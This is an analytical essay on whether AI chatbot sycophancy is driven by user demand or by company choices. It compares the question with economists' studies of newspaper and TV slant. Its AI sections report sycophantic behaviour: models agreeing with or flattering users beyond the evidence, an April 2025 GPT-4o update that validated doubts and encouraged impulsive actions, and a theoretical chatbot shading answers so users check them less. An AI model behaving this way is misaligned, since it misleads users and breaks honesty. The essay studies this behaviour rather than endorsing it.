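# Is AI sycophancy driven by supply or by demand?

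## What sycophancy is, and what it means for it to come from users or from companies

Sycophancy in an AI chatbot is the tendency of its answers to move towards what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence warrants. The economists Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, give the example of two people who ask an assistant about intermittent fasting. One mentions that there is a lot of science behind it, and gets an answer that begins "You're right" and cites studies that found benefits for weight and metabolism. The other says they have read that fasting is mostly a fad, and gets an answer that begins "You're right to be skeptical" and cites studies in which fasting had no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Neither answer has to contain a false sentence, since fasting can help people lose weight and still be no better than ordinary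 dieting, but each user gets only the evidence that fits the view they hinted at.

It is well established that chatbots are sycophantic, but less clear why. Users may reward agreement by rating it highly, coming back for it and paying for it, so that companies end up selling what their customers want. Or companies may cause it through what they choose or fail to prevent when they build the models. Economists had much the same argument about whether newspapers slant the news to please readers or to push their owners' views, and they worked out ways to tell the two apart.

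### Agreement, flattery and slant

When AI researchers first used the word "sycophancy", it implied a motive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) begins its history of the term with a 2021 description by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of people who "do whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Later definitions dropped the motive. A popular one, from Sharma and colleagues, covers any tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) give a reason for leaving motive out: a human flatterer wants something, whereas a chatbot's agreement comes from its training data, training objective and designers' choices. Anyone looking for intentions therefore has to look at the model's users and its maker.

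Judging whether an answer goes "beyond what the evidence warrants" requires a standard of comparison. When the correct answer is known, that is the standard. Otherwise, Cheng and Reshidi use the model's own best estimate, and call an answer sycophantic if it is closer than that estimate to what the user already thought. Suppose a user expects no weight loss from a diet, and the model's best estimate is four kilograms. An answer of two kilograms is sycophantic by this definition, even if the true figure turns out to be two.

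Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, though many tests have counted it as such. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues built a grading system that makes this distinction. An AI grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values, or impossible to check from outside. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The response fails only if it does not challenge a claim that needed correction, and attacking a valid claim gets a separate label. On 299 examples that three of the researchers had labelled, the grader matched the human majority 92% of the time. If people prefer agreeable answers mainly when their own claims are correct, they want recognition for being right, and their preference is not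 evidence of demand for sycophancy.

Flattery differs from agreement in that it is praise of the user's intelligence, writing or character. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers use "sycophancy" for both agreement with a person's position and validation of the person. The two can vary separately. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could turn agreement and praise up or down independently inside a model. They also note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models cave in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic on one that measures social validation. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has reduced "sycophancy" when it has reduced only one of the two. The newspaper comparison applies mostly to agreement about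 substance, because that resembles a paper telling its readers what they already think.

Slant, finally, is a consistent lean in content towards one political side, whoever the user is. The paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) treats it as a separate fault from sycophancy. If a left-wing user and a right-wing user ask the same political question, a sycophantic chatbot leans towards each user's views, while a slanted one leans the same way both times. A chatbot can do some of each. Users are poor judges of this bias. In experiments that the paper describes, participants thought an AI that validated them was unbiased and one that disagreed with them was biased, although the two were equally biased in opposite directions.

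### How companies train a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a program that predicts text. A company feeds it an enormous amount of writing and adjusts it until it is good at guessing what comes next. It also picks up how people write to each other, including their polite agreement. The company then trains it on examples of good responses so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

After that, the company needs a way to tell the model which answers are better, but nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a substitute for that formula. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the company collects many of these choices.

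The company uses people's choices between answers to build a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score meant to predict what people would choose. The standard formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero means people should split evenly, and a gap of one means about 73% should prefer the higher-scoring answer. Suppose people pick the more agreeable of two otherwise identical answers 55% of the time. Most of them would probably not notice such a slight preference, but the reward model will still learn to add about 0.2 points for agreement on every question where the pattern seems to apply.

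Companies then use the scores to train the chatbot. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it gives the model a prompt, rates the responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, are safe, follow the company's written rules and please users. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. Some of the rating no longer involves people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an exercise in which the company's model, Claude, wrote two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Written criteria of this kind are called a judge rubric, and a rubric that gives high marks for supportiveness may reward agreement even if no one intended it to.

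Users influence the model again when it is nearly finished. OpenAI tests a candidate with a small number of users, compares it with the current version, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use it. Some of that feedback goes back into training. After release, many assistants draw on the user's profile or past conversations (personalisation), which gives the model much more information about what a particular person would like to hear.

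So users' tastes can influence a model at several points, but always through a process the company built. This makes it hard to separate users' influence from the company's by inspection.

### Demand and supply as counterfactuals

We can call sycophancy demand-driven to the extent that it would fall if users valued agreement less but companies behaved as they do now. It is supply-driven to the extent that it would fall if companies made different choices but users stayed the same.

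"Went on behaving as they do now" has to mean that the companies keep the same procedures, not that they keep releasing the same model. A firm that trains on thumbs-up ratings would still do so, but if users stopped rewarding agreement, the ratings would change and so would the model.

The amounts of sycophancy due to demand and to supply need not add up to the total. A chatbot might give sycophantic answers to 20 questions in 100. If users stopped favouring agreement, the rate might drop to 8, and if the company instead stopped training on user ratings, it might drop to 6. Demand then accounts for 12 of the 20 and supply for 14. These add up to more than 20 because the ratings do harm only when users favour agreement *and* the company trains on them, so either change would remove some of the same sycophantic answers. The question of what percentage is the users' fault may therefore have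 no single answer, but the question of how far a given change would lower the rate does.

"Chose differently" also needs a specific alternative. A company could always remove the sycophancy by not releasing a chatbot, so if any alternative counted, all sycophancy would be supply-driven. Economists who study newspapers use as their reference point the amount of slant that would earn the paper the most profit, given what its readers want. The reference point for a chatbot can likewise be the amount of agreement that would earn the company the most profit, given what its users want.

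When a company knows its users enjoy agreement and deliberately supplies it, demand is working through supply. Executives made the decision and could have made another, but if customers had wanted blunt correction, the same company with the same greed would have sold them that instead. This case therefore counts as demand in the comparison with newspapers. The company may still deserve blame, since what caused the sycophancy and who is to blame for it are separate questions. Supply in the narrower sense begins where the company provides more or less sycophancy than would maximise its profit.

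### Owners, product decisions and accidents

People who say that sycophancy comes from the companies can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that an owner is using the product to push opinions. This is a classic worry about newspapers, and economists use the term "owner effect" for the part of an outlet's content that is due to who owns it, after accounting for its audience. In a chatbot, the effect would mostly show up as slant, so it can't easily explain an assistant that agrees with everybody. An owner with strong views on fasting, for example, would want both users to hear those views, and one of them would be told they were wrong.

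People who say sycophancy comes from companies may mean that a company chooses how much its model agrees with users, as it chooses a price. Companies do make such choices. OpenAI has let users choose among personalities that include friendly, candid and cynical, according to *Time*. Anthropic built training scenarios to reduce sycophancy in relationship advice, and the rate in its next model was half that of the previous one, though the company cautions that much else changed between the two. Its report on a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, describes markedly less sycophancy but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are discouraging or moralising, so Anthropic seems to have met a trade-off. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith tell the model to avoid sycophancy but concede that a commercial incentive might affect which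 traits the company brings out in it. If a company chooses the level of agreement that maximises profit, demand still explains the sycophancy, but the company may also choose a level far from that one.

Or they may mean that nobody chose sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT‑4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. By the company's account, the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its changes together had weakened the main signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and the company launched it. The sycophancy was an unintended by-product of training, and it passes both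 counterfactual tests. If users had not rated answers more highly for agreeing with them, the signal would have been different. If the company had weighted the signal differently, or listened to its testers, it would have shipped a different model. Other by-products depend less on users. If agreement comes from a badly worded judge rubric, or is left over from the text the model first learned to predict, only the company can remove it, however today's users' tastes change.

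### Why newspapers, and what is in dispute

Newspapers are a useful comparison because economists could measure the same problem there. A conservative newspaper in a conservative town may reflect its readers' preferences, its owner's, or both. Telling these apart requires cases where readers and owners want different things, and American newspapers supplied many. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the economists' distinction to chatbots, citing the finding that newspaper slant follows readers while ownership explains little of it. The paper studies how chatbots' political output differs between languages. It doesn't attribute the differences to either companies or users because it has no data on how firms divide their effort or how their users vary between languages, which most outsiders who study chatbots also lack.

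Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) concluded from experiments that people are drawn to AI that validates them, and that this gives companies a perverse incentive to train for it. Many specialists seem to share that view. Of the 106 whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, and 88.7% agreed that training on preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. The second figure is weaker evidence for either supply or demand than it appears, because preference training involves both users' tastes and companies' decisions.

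Bhattacharjee and colleagues, however, found only a weak preference for validating answers in three large sets of preference data, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate anyway. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report an experiment with 1,500 people in which users found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when it was instructed to be more sycophantic. They also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time. Companies could supply more of it, they write, and "currently abstain from doing so". This may be restraint by the companies, but Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation users like best. If so, demand could be setting the level, since companies would gain nothing by going higher.

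Others mainly blame the companies. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that the danger comes from the incentives and decisions of for-profit corporations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports ChatGPT users' own theories. Many believe that OpenAI made the product agreeable on purpose to keep users engaged, while others call it a side effect of training, and some blame users.

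Cheng and Reshidi explain sycophancy without assuming that users like agreement. In their model, the company wants its chatbot to look reliable, and users check an answer more often when it surprises them. Under some conditions, the company does best by shading answers towards what users already think, because users check those answers less often. If that is right, removing every reward for agreement from training would not remove this incentive.

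## How economists measured reader demand and owner influence in American newspapers

The simplest demand-side explanation of slanted news is that readers enjoy it. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) modelled this in *The Market for News*, assuming that readers prefer stories that fit their beliefs and that newspapers can slant a story by choosing which facts to leave out. In their example, unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and prints a photograph of a queue for benefits. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist. As with the two answers about fasting, neither story has to contain a false sentence.

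In their model, a newspaper receives a piece of data d and prints d + s, where s is the slant. A reader who believed b beforehand, and who pays a price P for the paper, gets

utility = ū − c·s² − k·(d + s − b)² − P

Here ū is the basic value of having a newspaper to read, c measures how much readers dislike slant itself, which takes effort to see through, and k measures how much they dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. A newspaper with no competitors can charge whatever its product is worth to readers, so it picks the slant they like best. That slant moves the story a fraction k/(c + k) of the way from the data to the reader's belief. Suppose a reader expects no economic growth, the data show 4%, and c and k are equal. The paper prints a story that suggests 2% growth. If k is zero, because readers want only information, it reports the data without slant.

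Competition does not remove this slant. When all readers share a belief, two rival papers charge less than a monopolist would but slant just as much. When readers disagree, a monopolist that sells to all of them slants towards the average belief, while two rivals move apart until each is 1.5 times as far from the centre as the most extreme readers. The rivals move apart because similar papers have to compete on price. Someone who reads both still gets the facts that each left out. Mullainathan and Shleifer give the example of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, where the left-wing press dug up facts that excused Clinton, the right-wing press dug up facts that counted against him, and someone who followed both could learn most of the truth.

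In this model, the people who run newspapers care only about money and the news still comes out slanted, so slant alone is not evidence that an owner is pushing an opinion. Slant could also come from owners, reporters or politicians, and Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) argue in *Media Bias and Reputation* that it could arise even if readers want only accuracy. To distinguish these causes, researchers had to measure slant, estimate which slant would sell best in each town, and compare that with what the town's newspaper printed. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) did this for several hundred American dailies.

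### Measuring slant with the language of Congress

The two main American parties choose different words to persuade people. In Congress in 2005, Republicans called the federal tax on inheritances the "death tax" 365 times and the "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Newspapers differ in the same way. The reputedly more liberal *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the conservative *Washington Times* used it only 1.3 times as often.

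Gentzkow and Shapiro built an index from 1,000 such phrases. They took the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the official transcript of debates, and removed those that were very rare or very common in newspapers. This excluded procedural language like "yield the remainder of my time", which is common in the *Record* but rare in the news. From the rest they kept the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases that best separated the parties, as measured by Pearson's chi-squared statistic. This statistic takes account of how often a phrase occurs as well as how one-sided its use is, whereas a simple ratio would have filled the list with phrases that a single Republican said once.

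For each phrase, they then estimated how its use changes with the politics of a member's constituency, measured by George W. Bush's share of the vote there in 2004. In a simplified example with only one phrase, members whose constituents gave Bush 40% use it once in every 1,000 partisan phrases, and members whose constituents gave him 60% use it three times. A newspaper that used it twice would score 0.50, halfway between. With all 1,000 phrases, a newspaper's score is the one that best fits its whole pattern of use, and phrases that vary more with politics count for more.

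A newspaper with a score of 0.47 therefore uses language similar to that of a member of Congress from a place where Bush won 47% of the vote. The index has no neutral point. It ranks papers from left to right but doesn't measure whether they depart from the evidence.

Gentzkow and Shapiro started with 433 English-language dailies, which had 74% of national daily circulation. They dropped four that have no local market, such as *USA Today*, leaving 429. They tried to count phrases only in the papers' own news reporting, excluding opinion pieces and agency stories. When they checked the results for seven of the phrases, about 71% of the uses were in the papers' own news stories, and most of the others were in opinion pieces they had failed to exclude.

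The index is noisy. The best check is on members of Congress, whose constituencies' votes are on record. Their scores have a correlation of 0.61 with those votes, so only about 37% of the variation in scores (0.61 squared) reflects real political differences, and the rest is noise. Newspapers have no true score to compare with, but their index scores have a correlation of 0.40 with reader ratings on a media directory website.

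### Estimating what readers wanted

The demand side of the study rests on a formula for how much a household values a newspaper:

value = ū − γ(slant − ideal)² + ε

The term ū covers everything about the paper except its slant, such as its local sports coverage, and ε covers the household's own quirks. Each zip code's ideal slant depends on how Republican the zip code is. The number γ measures how much readers mind when the paper departs from that ideal. A household reads the paper if the total is above zero.

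To estimate γ, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared zip codes within the same market, because papers in different places, such as Alabama and Massachusetts, differ in too many other ways. If readers care about slant, a right-leaning paper should do better in the Republican suburbs of its city than in the Democratic ones, and a left-leaning paper should show the opposite pattern. Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for each paper's general popularity in the market and for each zip code's income, education, race and similar characteristics. There are no voting figures by zip code, so they used the share of political donations that went to Republicans, in zip codes with at least 20 donors. Their circulation data covered 290 newspapers and 16,043 pairings of a newspaper with a zip code. As predicted, the further right a paper's language was, the more its readership rose with the Republican share of donations.

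Noise in the slant index makes this pattern look weaker than it is. Economists correct for this with an instrument, a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome in no other way. The instrument here is the Republican share of the vote in the paper's home market. This choice builds on a finding in *Who Affects Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* (George and Waldfogel 2003) that black people are more likely to buy a daily paper in markets with a larger black population, and white people in markets with a larger white one. Newspapers seem to cater to the larger groups in their markets. So a paper from a Republican market should lean right, and should therefore sell relatively well in the most Republican zip codes it reaches. Errors in counting phrases should be unrelated to how the home market votes, so they no longer weaken the measured pattern.

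With the instrument, the estimated effect was about 2.6 times as large, close to the 2.7 expected if 63% of the variation in the index is noise. The instrument is a bit weak. Its first-stage F-statistic, a standard measure of strength, is 8.8, and economists usually look for at least 10. The instrument also fails if papers from Republican markets appeal to Republican zip codes for some reason other than slant, such as more coverage of farming or church life. The controls for income, race and so on remove some of that problem, but probably not all. There is no instrument for the politics of the zip codes, so this part of the study depends on the assumption that newspapers did little to make their neighbourhoods Republican or Democratic.

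The published estimates imply a γ of about 214. Suppose 45% of households in a zip code read a paper with exactly the slant they want. If the paper's slant moves 0.04 from that ideal, which is about one standard deviation of slant across newspapers, the log odds that a household reads it fall by 214 × 0.04², or 0.34, and readership drops to 37%. A move half as large only lowers readership to 43%, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. An owner with opinions could therefore shade the news a little and lose few readers, and would lose many only by shading it a lot.

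Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that moving one standard deviation away from the best-selling slant would cost the average newspaper 18% of its variable profit (revenue minus the costs that rise with each copy). The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 38%.

The 18% figure is also less reliable because it was 3% when the study first came out as a working paper. The smaller number still circulates through summaries such as NBER's *What Drives the Political Slant of Daily Newspapers?* (2007). *Supplement to "What Drives Media Slant?"* (2010) attributes almost all of the change to leaving out zip codes where a paper sold no copies, which raised the estimate from under 4% to 21%. The new formula cannot include these zip codes because it uses the logarithm of the odds of reading, which is undefined where a paper has no readers. Both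 versions find that readers prefer like-minded papers, but how much money a paper would lose by ignoring that preference is much less certain.

### Separating owners from readers

On the supply side, the equation for the slant a paper chooses is

slant = ρ₀ + ρ₁·ideal + μ

where "ideal" is now the profit-maximising slant for the whole market and μ is the owner effect. For an owner who cares only about profit, ρ₀ is 0, ρ₁ is 1 and μ is 0. The reasoning behind the equation is in Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), the working-paper version of *What Drives Media Slant?*. An owner there weighs profit against the discomfort of publishing views they don't hold, and ends up at a weighted average of the two. Suppose readers' ideal is 0.44, the owner would like 0.52, and profit carries three times the weight of opinion. The paper comes out at 0.46. Three-quarters of that position follows the readers, and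 the owner has pulled the paper 0.02 to the right.

Economists can't separate an owner's influence on a single newspaper from anything else peculiar to that paper or its town. Newspaper chains solve this problem because one owner faces many different audiences. Of the 429 papers in the sample, 346 shared an owner with at least one other, and Gannett owned 91. The New York Times Company owned papers in New York City, where 28% voted Republican, in Sarasota, Florida, where 54% did, and in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where 67% did. If the company were imposing its politics, the Sarasota and Spartanburg papers should both have leaned further left than other papers in towns that voted the same way. So economists can test for an owner effect by checking whether papers with the same owner still resemble each other after adjusting for their readers' politics.

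Owners seem to influence their newspapers' slant until location is taken into account. The correlation between a newspaper's slant and the average slant of others with the same owner is 0.29, far too large to be chance. But chains tend to buy newspapers near one another, in places with similar politics, and newspapers in the same state cover the same events and share habits of speech. Once Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for the market's vote and the state, the correlation fell to 0.09, which could easily be chance. In their working paper, owners account for 13% of the variation in slant before any controls, 10% after controlling for readers' politics, 6% after also controlling for region, and nothing after controlling for state instead of region. This evidence is persuasive, but where a chain owns most of the newspapers in a state, controlling for the state may also remove some real owner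 influence.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that papers whose companies or executives donated more to Republicans did not lean further right. This evidence is very weak for independent papers, because the regression included only 13 of them. The researchers also examined three changes of ownership, which were too few to settle much.

Readers, by contrast, matter in every version of the calculation. When the Republican vote in a market is 10 percentage points higher, the local paper's score is about 0.015 higher, more than a third of a standard deviation. The figure is about the same among papers that share an owner, so conservative owners buying papers in conservative towns can't explain it.

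Conservative papers might still be making their towns conservative, rather than the reverse. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro used church attendance, measured by the share of survey respondents between 1972 and 1998 who said they went at least monthly. Churchgoing places vote more Republican, and it is hard to see how a newspaper's slant in 2005 could have affected church attendance in those earlier years. When they used only the part of the vote that church attendance predicts, the estimated effect on slant was 0.016 for every 10 points, nearly the same as before but much less precise.

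This instrument may also be flawed, because the list of Republican phrases includes "embryonic stem cell", "partial birth abortion" and "ten commandments". A newspaper in a devout town may print more about these subjects because its readers are devout, whatever their party, and the index would count this as a lean to the right. The calculation would then overstate the effect of readers' politics. But the newspaper would still be giving its readers what interests them, so the objection does little to support the case for owner influence.

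### How much readers and owners explain

Within states, differences in readers' politics account for 22% of the variance in measured slant, and differences between owners account for 4%. The standard errors are about 4 and 5 percentage points, and Gentzkow and Shapiro reject the hypothesis that the two shares are equal (p = 0.003). In a supplement, they repeat the calculation with other measures of politicians' ideology, with a different selection of phrases, and without cities that have several papers. The readers' share stays between 19% and 22%, and the owners' share between 0% and 5%.

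People cite the study as proof that readers drive the news, although readers account for only 22% of the variance in the index. Most of the rest is probably noise. If 63% of the variance is noise, readers account for 22 of the remaining 37 points, or about 60% of the real differences between newspapers. Gentzkow and Shapiro make this adjustment for readers in their working paper. The same arithmetic for owners gives about 10%, which leaves about 30% unexplained.

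The adjustment assumes that noise makes up the same share of the variance among newspapers as among members of Congress, where it could be measured. The share could be smaller for newspapers, because a newspaper prints far more words in a year than most politicians speak, which should make its score steadier. But it could be larger if newspapers differ less from one another than politicians do. The best support for the assumption is that correcting the demand estimates for noise changed them by almost exactly as much as the 63% figure predicts, though those estimates are imprecise.

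The uncertainty about owners' influence grows along with the estimate. The 4% attributed to owners could be as high as 13% within the usual margin of error, which would be about a third of the real variation (13 of 37 points). So the study is consistent with owners having no influence on the general slant of their papers, but also with their having a fair amount, though less than readers.

Both percentages describe differences between newspapers. If every owner pushed coverage to the right by the same amount, that push would explain none of the variance and would not appear in the chain comparison. It should show up in the average slant, though. The average paper's slant was 0.473, and Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated from their demand estimates that the profit-maximising slant was 0.460. The difference is statistically detectable but only a third of a standard deviation. By the arithmetic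 above, a difference that size would lose a paper about 2% of its readers.

Whether the press leaned left or right depends on the benchmark. It leaned left compared with voters, who gave Bush 53% of the vote in the average market in the sample, but slightly right compared with the slant that would have sold best. Readers in Republican towns want more conservative news than readers elsewhere do, but they do not seem to want it in the language of their member of Congress. This may be partly because newspapers are written and the *Congressional Record* is mostly speech.

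### Reporters and politicians

A newspaper could match its town's politics without catering to readers. Its reporters may come from the town, share its opinions, and accept lower pay if they can write what they think. A conservative town would then get a conservative paper even if the publisher ignored what readers wanted.

Gentzkow and Shapiro compare the salaries of reporters and editors, which come to roughly 10% of a typical paper's variable profit, with the 18% of that profit a paper would lose if its slant were one standard deviation from readers' ideal. A paper would follow its local reporters' views over its readers' wishes only if equally good reporters who would write what readers want cost 180% more. That seems unlikely because so many journalists move. Reporters and editors are 8 percentage points more likely than comparable professionals to live outside the state where they were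 born, and those who have moved earn slightly more, if anything, than those who stayed.

This argument depends on the 18% figure being accurate. In their working paper, Gentzkow and Shapiro used the old figure of 3% and put the necessary pay gap at 36%, which is still large but no longer absurd. This was a rough calculation for the *Washington Post*, based on an estimate of the newspaper's profit, staff numbers from a directory, and assumed salaries.

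Newspapers' Washington bureaus provide a better test. The people who write and edit bureau stories live in or near the capital, wherever the paper is sold. The slant of these stories followed the politics of the paper's home market about as closely as the slant of the rest of the paper did. If slant came from the staff's surroundings, Washington stories should have had a similar slant in every paper. Many papers have no Washington bureau, which limits the test's power, but the test does not depend on the profit estimate.

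Reporters' views may still matter. A publisher who wants a conservative paper may well hire conservative reporters, and Gentzkow and Shapiro think that such hiring is one of the likelier ways in which papers adapt to their readers. In that case, reader demand affects coverage through the choice of staff.

Politicians in office could also influence a paper's slant, since they can reward friendly papers with access and punish hostile ones. Republican towns tend to elect Republicans, so pressure from officials could look like catering to readers. But among markets with similar voters, papers in states with a Republican governor leaned very slightly to the left, by 0.009 on the index. The difference could be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for a rightward effect of at most an eighth of a standard deviation. The party of the local members of the House of Representatives made no detectable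 difference either. Republicans held both the White House and Congress in 2005, and the average paper was slightly to the right of its profit-maximising point, which could reflect a small amount of political pressure.

### Where the result may not hold

One of the three caveats Gentzkow and Shapiro attach to their conclusion is that their index adds up a year's coverage of every subject, so it can miss an owner who interferes only in stories that affect their own business. They cite work by Gilens and Hertzman, which found that newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 covered it more favourably than others did. Few readers have strong views on telecommunications regulation, so slanting that coverage would have cost an owner almost nothing and might have earned a good deal.

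They also warn that the result may not carry over to countries with a weaker press or more state ownership, and mention Silvio Berlusconi's influence over the Italian media. It may not even carry over to American television. In a study of cable news, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found that Fox News was much more conservative than it would have been if it had chosen its slant to attract the most viewers. This is consistent with owner influence, although the slant that attracts the most viewers may not be the one that earns the most money.

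American regulators have long limited media ownership in the belief that different owners bring different views. The study casts doubt on that belief, but it does not show that the market supplies as much variety as would be good for people. Nearly every local newspaper market in the sample was a monopoly, so most readers who wanted to see what their local daily had left out had no other local daily to buy. Only 29 papers were in cities with an independent rival, too few to test Mullainathan and Shleifer's prediction that rivals choose different slants, though the papers in those cities did differ somewhat more from what their readers' politics would predict.

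## Changes of ownership that changed the news

Gentzkow and Shapiro looked for owners' influence by comparing newspapers in a single year. The sale of an outlet allows a more direct test, because the owner changes while most of the audience stays the same. If the news then changes but the audience's tastes don't, the new owner is the most likely cause. Researchers have since studied sales of television stations in the United States and France and found that some new owners changed the news a great deal.

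### The stations Sinclair bought

In September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought the stations of Bonten Media Group, a smaller American company. Sinclair already owned well over a hundred local stations and had a conservative reputation. It made its stations carry centrally produced "must-run" segments, many of them featuring Boris Epshteyn, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Ten of the Bonten stations, in seven local markets, had their own news programmes. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) examined how those programmes changed.

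The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at stations that were sold with the change at similar stations that were not. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because Hurricanes Harvey and Irma filled the news that September regardless of who owned the station. Suppose a station spends 12% of its news on national politics before a sale and 16% afterwards, while its local rivals go from 12% to 13%. The rivals' one-point increase presumably reflects events, so the estimated effect of the sale is the other three points. The method assumes that, without the sale, the station would have changed as its rivals did. Nobody can observe that, but coverage changed in much the same way at both groups of stations over the summer and diverged only after the sale.

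The actual estimate was also about three points, an increase of roughly a quarter over the average station's coverage of national politics. Coverage of local politics fell by about 1.5 points. The Bonten stations had been slightly to the left of their rivals on a version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's congressional language index. After the sale they moved right by about one standard deviation of slant across local stations. Local stations differ much less from one another than politicians do, so a shift this big for a television station would be small for a member of Congress.

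The change did not attract viewers. The average news programme lost about 600 households relative to rivals, compared with a typical audience of 25,000. That drop could be chance, but the margin of error excludes a gain of more than about 700. This is the main reason to attribute the change to supply. If a station had been giving local people news they didn't want, and a new owner corrected the mistake, more of them should have watched. The explanation also can't be that Sinclair picked stations whose viewers were already conservative, because the method compares each station with its own past.

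Ten stations over four months is a small sample, and viewers may take longer than that to leave. Martin and McCrain suspected that they do, because news programmes on Sinclair's older stations had about 7,000 fewer households than rivals in the same markets, a gap of nearly 30% of a typical audience.

A change driven by supply can also come from cost-cutting rather than the owner's opinions. Sinclair can make a segment about Congress once and show it everywhere, while a report on a city council is useful in only one city. Martin and McCrain found that Sinclair increased coverage of scandals around Trump about as much as coverage of foreign policy. It did not increase coverage of crime, a subject that tends to help conservatives but needs local reporters. A company that cared only about helping Republicans would presumably have added crime stories and not Trump scandals. In business news,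 Dyer, Lang and Oh (2025) found a similar pattern in *Media Conglomeration, Local News, and Capital Market Consequences*: stations that Sinclair bought covered local firms less and became more alike. Cost-cutting therefore probably explains part of the move to national politics. It explains the move to the right less well, because a neutral segment would be just as cheap to share.

### Whether other large owners did the same

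In *Media Consolidation* (2026), Martin, McCrain, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi asked whether Sinclair was typical. They studied purchases by the three largest owners of American local television, Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, which together control 40% of the stations that produce news. They had transcripts from 723 stations between 2013 and 2019, and their preferred estimates again compare stations within the same market. They measured how local the news was by counting mentions of local places and politicians, but did not measure political slant.

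After Sinclair bought a station, mentions of local places fell by about 10%, and by the third year they were down 18%. After Nexstar bought one, they rose by about as much as they fell under Sinclair. Gray's purchases made no clear difference. Mentions of local politicians followed the same pattern, but the changes were larger.

All three companies could have saved money by sharing segments, so cost alone can't explain why Nexstar did the opposite of Sinclair. Martin and colleagues suggest that Nexstar used local news to attract people who would put up with more advertising, and that political aims may have been decisive at Sinclair. One family controls Sinclair, and its executives donate mostly to Republicans. Nexstar has no controlling shareholder, and its political action committee divides its donations evenly between the parties. Their explanation is reasonable, but with only three owners,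 nobody can test which of the many differences between the companies matters.

Viewers barely reacted to the changes. Ratings stayed flat after Sinclair's purchases, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.2% to 2.7% of the average. Ratings may have risen slightly at Nexstar's stations, but the evidence is weak. Viewers also tolerated more advertising. Sinclair lengthened advertising time by 6.3% and Nexstar by 3.9%, which added at most nearly one 30-second advertisement every half hour.

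These results cover several years, which largely removes the worry that Sinclair's stations would lose viewers gradually. Sinclair tends to buy stations whose news already has low ratings, which probably explains much of the gap that Martin and McCrain saw at its older stations.

One reason for the weak response is that people watch local news for the weather, sport and crime as well as for politics. Another is that many viewers may not know about the sale, because the presenters, time slots and branding usually stay the same. People must switch off if the changes go far enough. Martin and colleagues cite an extreme case from Knight and Tribin's work on Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez interrupted programmes to broadcast long political speeches. The changes at American stations were far milder.

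### French presenters who changed channels

Journalists, rather than managers or owners, may decide what goes on air. To find out how much journalists decide, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues followed French presenters and reporters as they moved between outlets (*Hosting Media Bias*, 2024). Their main analysis covers 12 television channels and six radio stations from 2005 to 2019. They sorted guests, including activists, think-tank staff and others who had publicly taken sides, into political camps and measured how much time each host gave to each camp.

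If hosts choose guests according to their own politics, they should invite the same sort of people after they move. If the channel decides, their guests should change. The model behind the study is

time share = host + channel + time + ε

where the "host" term is whatever a host takes from job to job, and the "channel" term is whatever changes with the employer. The "time" term covers the news of the week and the kind of people who tune in at that hour, and ε is what remains. The 4,456 hosts who worked for more than one outlet make it possible to tell the host and channel terms apart.

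A host might move from a channel where the right gets 30% of political guests' time to one where it gets 50%. A host with complete freedom would keep the right's share at 30%, while one with no freedom would raise it to 50%. In the data, hosts closed about 80% of the gap, which in this example would be 16 points. They did so almost immediately, and their choices had not been shifting in that direction before the move.

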